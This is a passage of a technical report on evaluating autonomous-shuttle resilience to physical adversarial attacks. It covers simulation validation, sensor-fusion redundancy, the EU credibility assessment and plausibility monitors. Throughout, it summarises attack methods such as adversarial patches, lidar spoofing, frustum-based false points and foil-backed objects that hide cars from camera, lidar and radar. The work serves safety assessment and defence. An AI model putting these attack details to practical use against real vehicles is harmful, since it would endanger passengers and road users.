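An assessor can check this by reading the proof and rerunning the 666 predictions for each picture. The remaining doubts are whether the software matches the proof, real stickers fit the limits and the test pictures resemble the route. A software update that changes the network invalidates the figure, but the developer can recalculate it automatically, without printing a poster or booking a test track.

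## Simulation studies

A simulator can reproduce the shuttle's whole approach to a parked car, whereas a certificate covers only one picture at a time. The approach takes several seconds, and the shuttle can brake at any point. The developer can run thousands of approaches overnight, including ones too dangerous for a track, and count how often the simulated shuttle hits the car. That count is only as reliable as the simulator's version of the attack. Some studies that use a simulator never simulate any driving.

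### Replay, closed loop and real hardware

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines the main types of virtual test. In open-loop testing, the system's actions don't affect the virtual environment. For example, the developer might replay a recorded drive, draw a poster into the camera images and check whether the software still detects the car. If the software brakes, the recording continues unchanged. In closed-loop testing, the software's actions change the input it receives next. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the vehicle's final computer, running its final software, to a simulated environment.

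| Test | What it can show about an attack | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop replay | Whether detections, tracks or the planned path change | How the vehicle's own reaction alters what it detects next |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether the vehicle stops, swerves or hits something | Anything the simulated sensors get wrong |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Whether processing delays and dropped frames help the attacker | Usually the sensor itself |

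Replay tests use real sensor data, but it can be hard to tell from their results how much harm an attack would cause. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against planning models on recorded drives. On one drive, a patch designed to cause collisions raised one model's collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3%. A random pattern also succeeded every time against another model by the study's measure of success, although the collision rate did not change.

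Some teams therefore follow replay with a closed-loop test. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) did so for an attack that falsifies the data vehicles share with each other. This attack is not physical, but the test design would also suit physical attacks. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the attack delayed braking for a stopped vehicle in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst run, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left before impact.

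Using a real vehicle in a simulation test adds less evidence than it seems to if the simulated data bypasses the sensors. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to feed a virtual scene to a real vehicle on a test bed. Engineers can insert a finished list of objects, which bypasses both the sensors and the perception software, insert raw data, which bypasses only the sensors, or stimulate the real sensors with light or radio waves. With an object list, the engineer has to decide in advance whether the attack hides an object, so the test gives no evidence on that point.

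### Why a miss rate does not predict a crash

Suppose a patch makes the detector miss the parked car in 70% of frames, and the tracker drops the car only after ten misses in a row. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the car in any given ten frames would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Over 60 frames, or three seconds at 20 frames a second, the chance of at least one run of ten misses would be about 39%.

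Real misses cluster because the shuttle moves only about 28 centimetres between frames, so the patch looks almost the same from one to the next. If the overall miss rate stays at 70% but 95% of misses are followed by another, the chance of missing all of a given ten consecutive frames rises from 3% to 44%.

Where the misses occur also matters. If they all fall between the point where the detector could first find the car and the last point where the shuttle could brake in time, the shuttle hits the car. If most of them occur so far away that the detector would have missed the car even without the attack, the attack achieves very little.

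### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured this gap for published attacks on stop signs. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and recorded how often four detectors missed them in each of nine distance bands. They then used a closed-loop simulator and randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output at the measured miss rates. The simulated car used a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot.

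The most effective attack caused a detector miss rate of 71.2%, and the average over five attack-detector combinations was about 45%. Yet the car never ran past the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks had too little effect at the distances where the car had to start braking, so the tracker always confirmed the sign in time.

The 71.2% figure was also a poor measure of the attack. It gives equal weight to all nine distance bands, although the detector, YOLOv2, never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. The same average for the unaltered sign is 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

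Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for how a sign's size in the image changes as a car approaches. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the share of frames in which the sign is *s* pixels wide is proportional to 1/*s*². Most frames therefore show a small sign, whereas earlier attackers had given every size equal weight. The team weighted each size by how often it occurs and ignored distances at which the car could not yet detect the sign or could no longer stop. The table shows miss rates within the remaining range. The original attacks caused no violations at any of these speeds.

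| Detector | Misses, original attack | Misses, redesigned attack | Runs past the stop line at 25, 30 and 35 mph, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 33.1% | 84.6% | 100%, –, – |
| YOLOv3 | 33.8% | 65.6% | 40%, 100%, – |
| YOLOv5 | 26.6% | 57.4% | 10%, 80%, 100% |

Dashes mark speeds the team excluded, since the comparison covers only cases where the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. The 10% result needed a further change to the attack. On average, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. A developer who had cited the earlier attacks' failures as evidence of resilience would have been relying on the attackers' poor choice of distances.

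The original result of zero violations also depended on the car's settings. With YOLOv5 at 35 mph and gentle braking, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With hard braking, it caused none with either setting. The simulation also deleted detections independently within each distance band, so it could not reproduce the clusters of missed detections that a real patch tends to cause.

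Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap for pedestrians. A published T-shirt pattern led to collisions in about 47% of runs, and their redesign raised this to 82%. Their collision table has no row for an ordinary T-shirt, so it is unclear what share of the collisions the pattern caused.

### Closed-loop attacks since 2025

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested patches against three complete driving programs from a public CARLA competition, without changing their code. Patches that made the vehicle stop often worked across programs. Steering attacks were harder, because two of the programs ignore the neural network's steering if its planned path points too far from the next GPS target.

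That rule is a safeguard, but the attacker in the study knew only the program's neural network. The shuttle's attacker knows the whole design and could aim for a steering error just small enough to escape the rule.

*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack can depend on how long its pattern stays in view. The researchers hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red flower and put it on simulated pedestrians' T-shirts. One pedestrian never made the car stop in ten runs, and neither did two pedestrians who stood still with half the pattern each. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in view, it came to a full stop in up to 50% of runs. The pattern itself worked, since the car also stopped when it was on a signpost, but it was too small on one T-shirt and not in view for long enough on people standing still.

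*Beyond Crash*, from February 2026, puts the attack on another vehicle so that it stays in the victim's view. In CARLA, the attacker's car drove about 12 metres ahead of the victim with a screen on its back. A rear-facing camera tracked the victim, and software switched the screen between patterns for five steering angles to lead the victim to the wrong destination. The team took 13 ordinary routes and created three alternatives for each, with one, two or three junctions. A hijack counted as successful if the victim came within a few metres of the attacker's destination before a time limit.

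The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each of two driving models. Across both models, it worked in 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one junction and 20 of 26 on routes with three. Some attempts failed because the simulation software crashed. On one route tested under 14 combinations of weather and light, the attack fell short in heavy rain at noon and at sunset, and when low sun reflected off the attacker's car.

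LGS, the smoothing defence described earlier, cut the attack's successes from 13 of 14 single-junction routes to 9. In the four additional failures, the victim still followed at least 98% of the attacker's route before drifting off near the end, so judging LGS by the success rate alone would overrate it.

The indoor test with model cars, described earlier, was much narrower than the simulation. The victim car was supposed to drive straight while the attacker's car displayed a fixed sequence of patterns. The victim car steered as the attacker intended, but the test did not show that the feedback loop can hijack a real vehicle's route. The claim about the shuttle covers only printed material and a lidar spoofer, not a screen on another vehicle.

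A study can use a driving simulator without testing the whole driving system. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used CARLA only to produce images of trucks with patches, then ran a detector on those images. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, December 2025) also measured results by frame. It tested road paintings that look like a vehicle from one viewpoint, taking 25 measurements per metre of the approach. The paintings began to fool detectors about 10 metres away and succeeded every time by 7 metres, at speeds from 20 to 50 mph.

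A separate simulation of a vehicle network then assumed that the false object triggers hard braking and emergency messages. A measure of how outdated vehicles' safety information was rose by 68% to 89%. The study does not report whether the vehicle in CARLA braked.

The short range may make the attack less dangerous, although Shuvo and Hossain argue the opposite because a vehicle at 50 mph has only 0.18 seconds to react. At 20 frames a second, 0.18 seconds is three or four frames, and Apollo's tracker is set to accept an object only after four detections in a row. The vehicle could drive over the painting before it started to brake. At 20 mph, the last 7 metres take about 0.8 seconds, so needless braking is more plausible.

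Even in closed-loop simulation, the measure has to match the claim. *AD²* uses a widely used driving score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A vehicle that hits one pedestrian and finishes its route scores 50, the same as one that stops halfway without hitting anyone.

### Paper, lenses and laser pulses

A simulated poster can have exactly the colours its designer chose, but a printer cannot reproduce all of them, and sunlight, dirt and the camera change them further. Simulators also introduce distortions. Wong and colleagues had to allow for CARLA's daytime lighting, which bleached the colours of their patches. Tests in simulated bad weather have the same weakness. The paintings in *PHANTOM* were less effective in rain, but that result depends as much on how CARLA simulates rain as on the attack itself.

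A real lens adds blur, distortion and flare, and automatic exposure can change the whole image when a bright light enters the view. Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which records the image row by row, so a rapidly flickering light appears as stripes. A simulator that renders all rows of a frame at the same instant cannot produce those stripes, so the camera would wrongly appear to resist the light.

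Lidar is even harder to simulate. A simple model traces a ray to the nearest surface and returns the distance. It doesn't include the pulses a spoofer would imitate or the rule for accepting an echo, so the tester can only add or delete points by hand. The simulation then shows what would happen if a spoofer could make those same changes. A developer who had modelled the 2023 removal attack on the two lidars that largely resisted it would have got a reassuring result, which no longer held once a new pulse pattern defeated both.

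These errors matter more for attacks than for ordinary scenes because attackers search for extremes. A program that designs posters in a simulator may choose one that exploits a quirk of the graphics and fails when printed, in which case the developer loses a day at the track. The program may also miss a poster that depends on an effect the simulator lacks, and nobody would notice the omission.

### Checking the simulator against the track

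Ciuffo and colleagues suggest validating a complete simulator in three steps, which a developer can adapt to attacks. First, a person drives the shuttle along the track with the poster or spoofer in place, and the simulator recreates the same path. The developer compares the raw data from the two, such as the colours of the poster in the image and the number of lidar points on the parked car at each distance. Next, the developer compares what the perception system detects, including how many misses occur in a row. Finally, the software drives on the track and in the simulator, and the developer compares stopping distances and collisions.

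The comparison should focus on the effect of the attack. In the invented track exercise described earlier, the shuttle stopped 6 metres short of the dummy car with no attack and 1.5 metres short under the most effective spoofing attack. Suppose the simulator gives 6.1 and 5.2 metres. It is within 2% of the track result for the ordinary stop, but it predicts that the attack reduces the margin by 0.9 metres, when on the track it reduced it by 4.5, so the simulator misses 80% of the effect.

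The developer should also include blank posters and attacks that failed on the track, because otherwise a simulator that exaggerates every attack would pass. Writing down the simulator's predictions before the track runs also helps, as does keeping some attacks out of the set used to adjust it.

If the developer uses the simulator to choose which posters to print, the simulator's ranking of attacks must also roughly match the ranking from track tests. A few dozen track runs can be enough to show that the simulator ranked the most dangerous attack last.

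### The EU's credibility assessment

Part 4 of Annex III to the EU regulation sets out how an authority decides whether to trust a manufacturer's simulations. The manufacturer has to produce a "simulation handbook". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking, but left Part 4 unchanged. Part 4 does not mention attacks, so the right-hand column below suggests what each item would involve for the shuttle.

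| What the manufacturer documents | What it would involve for a simulated attack |
|---|---|
| Every version of the tools used for approval, with results traceable to a version | Which model of the spoofer produced which runs |
| The skills and training of the people who validate and use the tools | Experience with spoofers and printed patches |
| The data used to calibrate and validate the models | Recordings from sensors under attack |
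| Assumptions, known limits and the accepted difference from reality | For example, that each laser pulse returns one echo |
| Checks for coding and numerical errors, and the inputs that affect results most | Whether small changes in colour or pulse timing alter the outcome |
| Comparisons with the real world, using stated measures and thresholds | Miss rates and stopping distances with and without the attack |
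| Uncertainty in the data, parameters and structure of the models | How far the attack's real strength could exceed the simulated one |

The manufacturer must add safety margins where the results are uncertain. The assessment sets the limits within which the simulator can be used to support approval.

The authority must assess the documents, and it may also run physical tests of the complete simulator and audit the manufacturer later. It may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of the team's expertise with its own, which is odd because few vehicle makers have much experience of attacking lidars.

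The regulation sets no numerical threshold for how closely a simulation must match reality. Ciuffo and colleagues consider it practically impossible to provide meaningful thresholds for every kind of simulator, so the manufacturer proposes them and the authority judges whether they are adequate. The non-binding guidance from Ciuffo and colleagues includes a NASA scale from 0, for little or no evidence of validation, to 4, where all outputs match the real system across its full range of operation.

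### Does validation on ordinary traffic carry over?

Ciuffo and colleagues stress that validation holds only within the range of conditions in the real-world data, and that the manufacturer must state how far the simulator's use extends beyond that range. Ordinary traffic contains no posters designed to fool the shuttle and no spoofed laser pulses, so a camera or lidar model validated only on such traffic is untested for these attacks, even if it scores 4 for ordinary driving. Validation on ordinary traffic can still apply to the same simulator's models of the brakes, tyres and road, because a poster does not change how the shuttle slows down.

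A developer can use the well-validated parts of the simulator without simulating an attack. The simulator deletes the parked car from the perception system's output for longer and longer periods until the shuttle hits it. In the simplified example at the start, the shuttle could first detect the car at 40 metres and had to start braking at about 8 metres, so an attack would have to keep the system from detecting the car three times in a row for about 5.8 seconds. Track tests are needed to determine whether a poster or spoofer can do that.

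## Analyses of redundancy between sensors

Developers can cite redundancy between sensors as a reason why an attack on perception will fail, since an attacker has to hide an object such as a parked car from a camera, a lidar and a radar at once. The three use different physical signals, so a printed pattern that confuses the camera is an ordinary flat surface to the lidar, and a laser aimed at the lidar has no effect on the radar. Whether the attack fails also depends on how the software combines the sensors and on whether one attack can affect several of them.

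Automotive radar software commonly discounts echoes from stationary objects, so the argument about a parked car may depend on only two of the shuttle's three sensors, the camera and lidar.

### What happens when sensors disagree

In late fusion, separate software for each sensor produces its own list of objects, and a final step merges the lists. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examined two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, which both merge the lists using rules that engineers wrote by hand. If the camera's list contains a car and the lidar's does not, a rule decides whether the car stays in the merged list.

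The choice of rule makes some attacks harder and others easier. The table assumes that an attack fools each sensor 10% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule for accepting an object | Real car hidden | False car accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensors, either is enough | 1% | 19% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 19% | 1% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The claim about the shuttle concerns hitting a real car, so a developer who cared only about the claim would choose the first rule, even though an attacker could then make the shuttle brake by fooling a single sensor into reporting an obstacle. Voting among three sensors balances the risk of hitting a car against the risk of braking for a false obstacle, but an attacker who fools two of the sensors controls the result.

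In early fusion, a neural network converts the camera image and the lidar points into arrays of numbers called features, combines them and produces a single list of objects, so there are no separate lists to compare. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that most recent research models work this way because it is more accurate. Training determines how much weight each sensor gets, without a hand-written rule for disagreements, and ordinary driving data contain few examples of a sensor that somebody has deliberately deceived.

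Cascaded fusion uses detections from one sensor to decide where to look in the data from another. If the camera misses a parked car, the software may never examine the lidar points that show it. Adding lidar to such a system improves its distance estimates but doesn't help it find cars the camera missed.

### Between 1% and 10%

Suppose 10% of the attacks in a test fool the camera and 10% fool the lidar. If the two outcomes are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks fool both sensors. But the joint rate could be anywhere from 0%, if no attack fools both, to 10%, if the same attacks fool both. Using objects designed to fool both sensors pushes the rate towards 10%.

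Reliability engineers often describe common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both channels, and that the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability *p*, then

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* at 10%, the joint rate is 1% when β is 0, 1.8% when β is 0.1, 5.3% when β is 0.5 and 10% when β is 1. The proportional increase is much larger for reliable channels. In the earlier example, where each sensor misses a car once in 1,000 approaches, a β of 0.1 raises the joint rate from one in a million to about one in 10,000.

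For duplicated hardware, engineers can estimate β from failure records or checklists. Those estimates do not apply to attacks, because an attacker can raise β by designing an object that affects both sensors.

Failures can coincide even when nobody intends them to. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities work separately from the same specification. Each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs were reliable individually, and six of them passed all one million tests. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times as often as independence would predict, partly because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. The experiment covered only one problem, so it does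 not give a value of β for the shuttle, but it shows that the developer has to measure independence rather than infer it from separate development.

Even if the two sensors did fail independently, the shuttle would still be vulnerable to someone who attacks both at once. If a poster hides the car from the camera in 60% of approaches and a spoofer independently hides it from the lidar in 80%, both sensors miss the car in 48% of approaches. The 1% figure assumes that each attack usually fails.

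### One object, several sensors

Cao and colleagues looked for a single object that would evade both camera and lidar. They changed the object's shape because this moves the lidar points and also alters the camera image, whereas a sticker changes only the colours and barely affects the lidar. Starting with digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, they used gradients to adjust the surfaces until the detection models missed the objects. Surface points moved by about 3 centimetres on average.

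An attack counted as successful only if the camera model and the lidar model both missed the object. No late-fusion rule can recover an object that neither model detected.

| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Cone, bench and toy car added digitally to 100 recorded street scenes each | Detected in every scene | Missed by both sensors in 91% to 100% of scenes |
| Full-size 75 cm cube, with a real lidar on a vehicle | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
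| Miniature cone, with a phone camera and a real lidar | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed by both sensors at 18 of 20 positions |
| Cone in a simulator, with Apollo driving at 30 km/h | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

Random dents of about the same size succeeded in only 8% of scenes, so most of the effect came from the design of the shape.

The physical tests are narrower than the simulation. The team lost access to its vehicle early in the project, so the full-size test covers only the lidar and an older detection model. In the miniature test, the cone's distance from the sensors was equivalent to 3 to 3.5 metres at full size. Cao and colleagues give a braking distance of 7 metres at 25 mph, so a car at that speed would have had to start braking farther away. The test shows that the effect persists with a printed object and real sensors, but not that it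 lasts throughout a car's approach.

This attack falls outside the claim about the shuttle, which concerns a parked car and an attacker who may use printed sheets but not 3D-printed objects. The developer would still have to justify excluding the attack, since a heavy object in the road can injure passengers too.

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on camera, lidar and radar that uses a piece of cardboard with a colour pattern and metal foil on it. The pattern affects the camera, the board adds or blocks lidar points, and the smooth foil deflects radio waves away from the radar. The foil does not have to cover the whole car, because radar software ignores echoes below a threshold. Lowering that threshold would produce false alarms from trees and lamp posts.

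In tests with a real vehicle, two small objects of this kind continuously hid a car from software that fused all three sensors. Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who fully understood the fusion system and could choose the road, weather and target. These assumptions are appropriate for testing a claim about the worst available attack.

Their set-up differs from the shuttle's in that the objects can hang in the air between the two vehicles, for instance from drones, which the shuttle's attacker model does not allow. Still, the result makes it hard to justify deleting the foil-backed poster from the developer's list of attacks because foil is not printed material.

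### Fooling fusion through one sensor

An attacker may not need to interfere with the second sensor. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) first tests simple lidar spoofing, which places false points without regard to what the camera shows. This spoofing generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four camera-lidar models in this test. It succeeded more often against the fourth, but nearly 40% of that model's detections were false even without an attack.

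A single camera measures direction much better than distance, and the team then exploited this weakness. A car's outline in the image corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region, called a frustum, that widens with distance from the camera. False lidar points anywhere in that region line up with the car in the image, so the two sensors appear to agree. In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 lidar points. Twenty false points placed 7 metres behind it were enough to make the software report the car at the false position. A 7-metre error would use up nearly all of the shuttle's 8-metre stopping distance.

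Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such attacks on recorded street data, using three lidar-only and four fusion models. For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, placing the right number of false points at the right distance created a false object. At 35 metres, the right combination hid about half of the cars from every model but one.

A car counted as vulnerable in these figures if any one of many combinations worked, so the figures are not success rates. They are closer to the largest value of P(hit | *a*), which the resilience claim is about, provided that an attacker can find the right combination and maintain it as the shuttle moves. In the physical test, the team moved false points back and forth behind a real car, but the spoofer and the victim's lidar were stationary. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues later kept a device aimed at a lidar travelling at 60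 km/h, which removes part of the difficulty of maintaining an attack on a moving vehicle.

Cheng and colleagues designed patches to attack the camera input of six early-fusion models and left the lidar data unchanged. With a patch on the target object, its average detection score, the model's confidence that the object is there, fell from 0.728 to 0.156. This was a 79% drop, compared with 90% for a camera-only model, so the intact lidar data prevented little of the damage. The object disappears from the final list of detections if its score falls below the developer's threshold.

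A patch on the road, away from any target, reduced average precision from 0.824 to 0.353 in one model and from 0.886 to 0.553 in another, but barely affected the other four. All six used a camera and a lidar, so counting sensors would not have revealed this difference.

The physical evidence is limited here too. The team photographed pedestrians with and without a printed patch nearby, but paired the photographs with lidar data from a recorded scene of similar geometry. With the patch, the pedestrians' average detection score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. Under late fusion with the either-sensor rule, a separate lidar detector could have kept them on the list of detected objects.

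Systems that combine camera and radar have a similar weakness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two object detectors and three models that estimate distance. They altered the data from one sensor at a time, for example by blurring the image. Moderate changes to the camera data severely degraded performance on both tasks, while changes to the radar data had little effect on object detection.

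Zhou, Wu and colleagues attribute the second result partly to the models' heavy dependence on the camera. A developer might present this result as evidence that the system resists radar attacks. But if corrupting the radar data makes little difference because the model hardly uses them, the radar provides little backup when the camera fails.

### A gap in the research

These studies make up most of a small literature. Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies and called fusion the least examined target, although fusion and radar had seven studies each. Of the seven fusion studies, five concern detecting objects and two concern how a vehicle determines its own position. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion as a defense without showing that it would stop that attack.

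Khan, Islam and Hasan's own simulation of an attack combining an infrared laser with lidar spoofing does little to fill the gap. They imitated the laser by pasting a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded street scene, and the spoofer by adding a matching cluster of lidar points. The software detected a pedestrian with a score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the same scene.

Khan, Islam and Hasan describe their detection model, PointPillars, as a fusion model. Hallyburton and colleagues list it as lidar-only, and its standard form does not use camera images. If Khan, Islam and Hasan used that form, the pasted picture had no effect and the result shows only that false lidar points can fool a lidar detector. Repeating the test without the picture would show whether it had an effect. They also assume in the simulation that the attacker can produce both the camera and lidar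 effects, although they acknowledge that filters in automotive cameras block much infrared light.

### A missing sensor and a deceived one

A developer may have good evidence that the shuttle copes when a sensor stops working. Euro NCAP's *Sensor Blocking Method* (2025) describes how to produce such evidence for driver-assistance systems. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating organisation, has applied the method since January 2026. A laboratory covers the forward radar with a 20-centimetre square of absorbing foam, which weakens the echoes by about 50 decibels, a factor of 100,000. It also covers all or half of the forward camera's view with opaque material. In some tests, the sensor must go from clear to blocked within two seconds while the car is moving. The tests check that the car doesn't carry on with reduced ability and that the driver knows why assistance is unavailable.

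Covering a camera tests how the system handles the loss of a sensor, since software can recognise the dark image and disregard it. A deceived sensor, however, continues to produce plausible data. For example, a lidar under a removal attack may return normal points from the road and buildings but none from a parked car. Software that checks whether the lidar is working could find nothing wrong, and the fusion step would continue to rely on the lidar's data.

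A blocking test therefore gives evidence about some blinding attacks, but almost none about posters or frustum attacks. It also does not establish what a driverless shuttle should do, since no driver can take over.

### What fusion is worth

Fusion still makes attacks harder. Simple spoofing that works on a lidar-only system mostly failed against the fusion models that Hallyburton and colleagues tested. Attacking each sensor separately takes more equipment, and the attacks have to work at the same time, which is why Cao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues designed a single object instead. Both teams also assumed full knowledge of the target system. Needing that knowledge is an obstacle for many attackers, but not for the attacker in the shuttle's claim.

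Researchers can measure the benefit of redundancy by comparing the effort needed to defeat the fused system with the effort needed to defeat each sensor alone. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes a study in which attacking the camera and lidar together worked better than attacking either alone.

Cao and colleagues suggest adding cameras and lidars at widely separated positions, because a shape that hides an object from one angle may not hide it from another. They also suggest adding radar, but warn that changing an object's shape can affect its radar echoes too. Either measure may make an attack harder, but a developer would have to test it against an attacker who knows about the extra sensors.

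### What a redundancy analysis should contain

A diagram of three sensors feeding into a box marked "fusion" does not establish redundancy. An analysis that supports the claim about the shuttle needs at least the following.

1. A test of what each sensor can do alone. The developer switches off the others and checks whether the shuttle still detects the parked car early enough to stop. A radar that ignores parked cars does not count as a channel for this claim.

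2. A search for shared causes. These include properties of the object, such as its shape and material, and features of the vehicle, such as a common clock, a shared calibration or sensors mounted side by side. The search should continue past the point of fusion, since a single tracker can discard a car that every sensor has detected.

3. The rule for each kind of disagreement. The analysis should state what the shuttle does when only the camera detects a car, when only the lidar does, and when they report it at different distances, as well as how long each disagreement may last. With early fusion, the developer has to find this out by experiment. Any runtime checks that compare the sensors need their own tests.

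4. Joint attack tests. The testers design attacks against the whole fused system, including single objects that affect several sensors and a poster and spoofer used together. They also try deceiving one sensor in a way that remains consistent with the others.

5. Results for each sensor as well as for the vehicle. Without them, an assessor cannot tell whether the sensors fail separately or together.

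A hypothetical example shows why the last item matters. In 100 runs with a poster and a spoofer, the camera fails to detect the car in time in 20 runs, the lidar fails in 20, and both fail in 16. If the failures were independent, both sensors would be expected to fail in only 4 runs. The beta-factor formula gives a β of about 0.8, far too high to treat the sensors as separate safeguards against these attacks. The developer should examine what the 16 runs have in common. The cause might be a filter that discards the edge of the road from both sensors' data to save computing time, in which case adding another lidar behind the same filter would not help.

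## Tests of plausibility monitors

A developer can also give the shuttle a plausibility monitor, which checks perception outputs as the shuttle drives and flags any that conflict with physics, past frames or other sensors. The monitor does not have to recognise the cause of an error, such as a poster or a laser pulse. For example, if the software reports a pedestrian travelling at 50 km/h along the middle of the road, the monitor can flag the report as wrong whatever caused it.

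| Kind of check | What the monitor compares |
|---|---|
| Physical | An object in the lidar data with the gap it should leave in the echoes from behind it |
| Temporal | An object's movement with the usual movement of its class |
| Cross-sensor | The camera's account of a car with the lidar's |
| Map or context | An object with the map, the rest of the scene or the shuttle's own speed |

### Shadows in the lidar data

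A real car blocks laser pulses, so the lidar receives no echoes from the road behind it. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) calls this gap a 3D shadow and reports one behind 597 of 607 objects in recorded street scenes. A spoofed object tends to lack a clean shadow, because each false point removes only one real echo from the area behind it. The paper's monitor, also called Shadow-Catcher, uses this difference to detect spoofed objects.

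1. It takes each box from the detector and draws lines from the lidar past the box's corners to find where the shadow should be. The shadow's length is *dh*/(*H* − *h*), where *d* is the object's distance, *h* its height and *H* the height of the lidar. With a lidar 2.5 metres above the ground, a car 1.5 metres high and 10 metres away should have a 15-metre shadow.
2. It looks for points inside that region, up to 20 centimetres above the ground. Points close to the object or near the shadow's centre line count for more. If the combined score, from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.2, the shadow is anomalous.
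3. A small classifier then decides whether the anomalous shadow belongs to a false object or to a real one whose shadow an attacker has filled with false points.

Hau and colleagues added false cars, pedestrians and cyclists to 600 recorded scenes, 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle. The monitor's second step detected 94% of them and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. The test assumed an attacker who can add at most 200 points. Beyond about 10 metres, real echoes are so sparse that even this attacker could imitate a shadow. The improved 2023 spoofer could place more than 6,000 points, so detection within 10 metres is now doubtful too.

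*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes CARLO, which checks for laser pulses that seem to pass through a solid vehicle. CARLO first calculates what share of the points in the vehicle's direction lie behind it, which takes about 5 milliseconds and settles the clear cases. For the rest, it divides the vehicle's box into 25-centimetre cells and counts how many are empty space, which takes about 100 milliseconds. Against the strongest attacks tested, CARLO cut the success rate of spoofing a vehicle 5 to 8 metres ahead from more than 95% to below 9.5%. The average success rate with CARLO across all attack strengths was about 5.5%.

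At least 99.5% of CARLO's alarms in that test were correct. That share depends on how many attacks the test contains, and this test contained many. It therefore doesn't show how often CARLO would raise alarms in driving without attacks, all of which would be false.

### Movement that fits the label

An attacker may want a vehicle to mistake the car ahead for a person and brake hard. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, a monitor designed to detect this. Tracking software already describes each object as a sequence of boxes, each with a position, a height and a width. PercepGuard feeds the boxes one at a time into a small neural network that keeps a running summary and classifies the object from the boxes alone. If the result differs from the detector's label after at least five frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

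The monitor wrongly flagged 5% of objects in real driving video and 8% in a simulator. Man and colleagues note that five frames take only 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But the real driving video had five frames a second, so five frames covered nearly a second of movement. Accuracy may be lower when an object has had only 0.17 seconds to move.

PercepGuard can also use context, such as the vehicle's own speed. When one car follows another at 30 mph, the car in front hardly moves in the image, much like a person standing in front of a stationary vehicle, but the speed reading rules out a person. In road tests, the team used a screen or a projector to alter the back of a moving truck, and PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In both failures the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The shuttle never exceeds 20 km/h, so its speed would often be less informative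 than that of a car on a main road.

### Monitoring without a list of objects

Shadow-Catcher, CARLO and PercepGuard need a list of detected objects, but a network that turns camera images directly into driving commands may not produce one. The detector in *AD²* therefore works on the images themselves. It takes the latest images from three cameras with overlapping views, and the three from a twentieth of a second earlier, and reduces each image to 64 numbers. One part of the detector compares the cameras with each other, and another compares the two moments. The detector then labels the latest images as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or false objects added digitally.

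The detector made no mistakes on 4,450 simulated test samples. It was trained on the same three attacks it was tested on, though on a different route, so this result is weak evidence about how it handles unfamiliar attacks. The test did not include posters or lidar spoofing, which are the attacks the shuttle's claim concerns.

### False alarms per hour

At ten frames a second, the shuttle processes 36,000 frames an hour. A monitor that raises one false alarm in 10,000 frames therefore raises one about every 17 minutes. If every alarm stopped the shuttle, most passengers would not ride it again. To limit needless stops to one in 1,000 hours, the monitor could raise at most one false alarm in 36 million frames.

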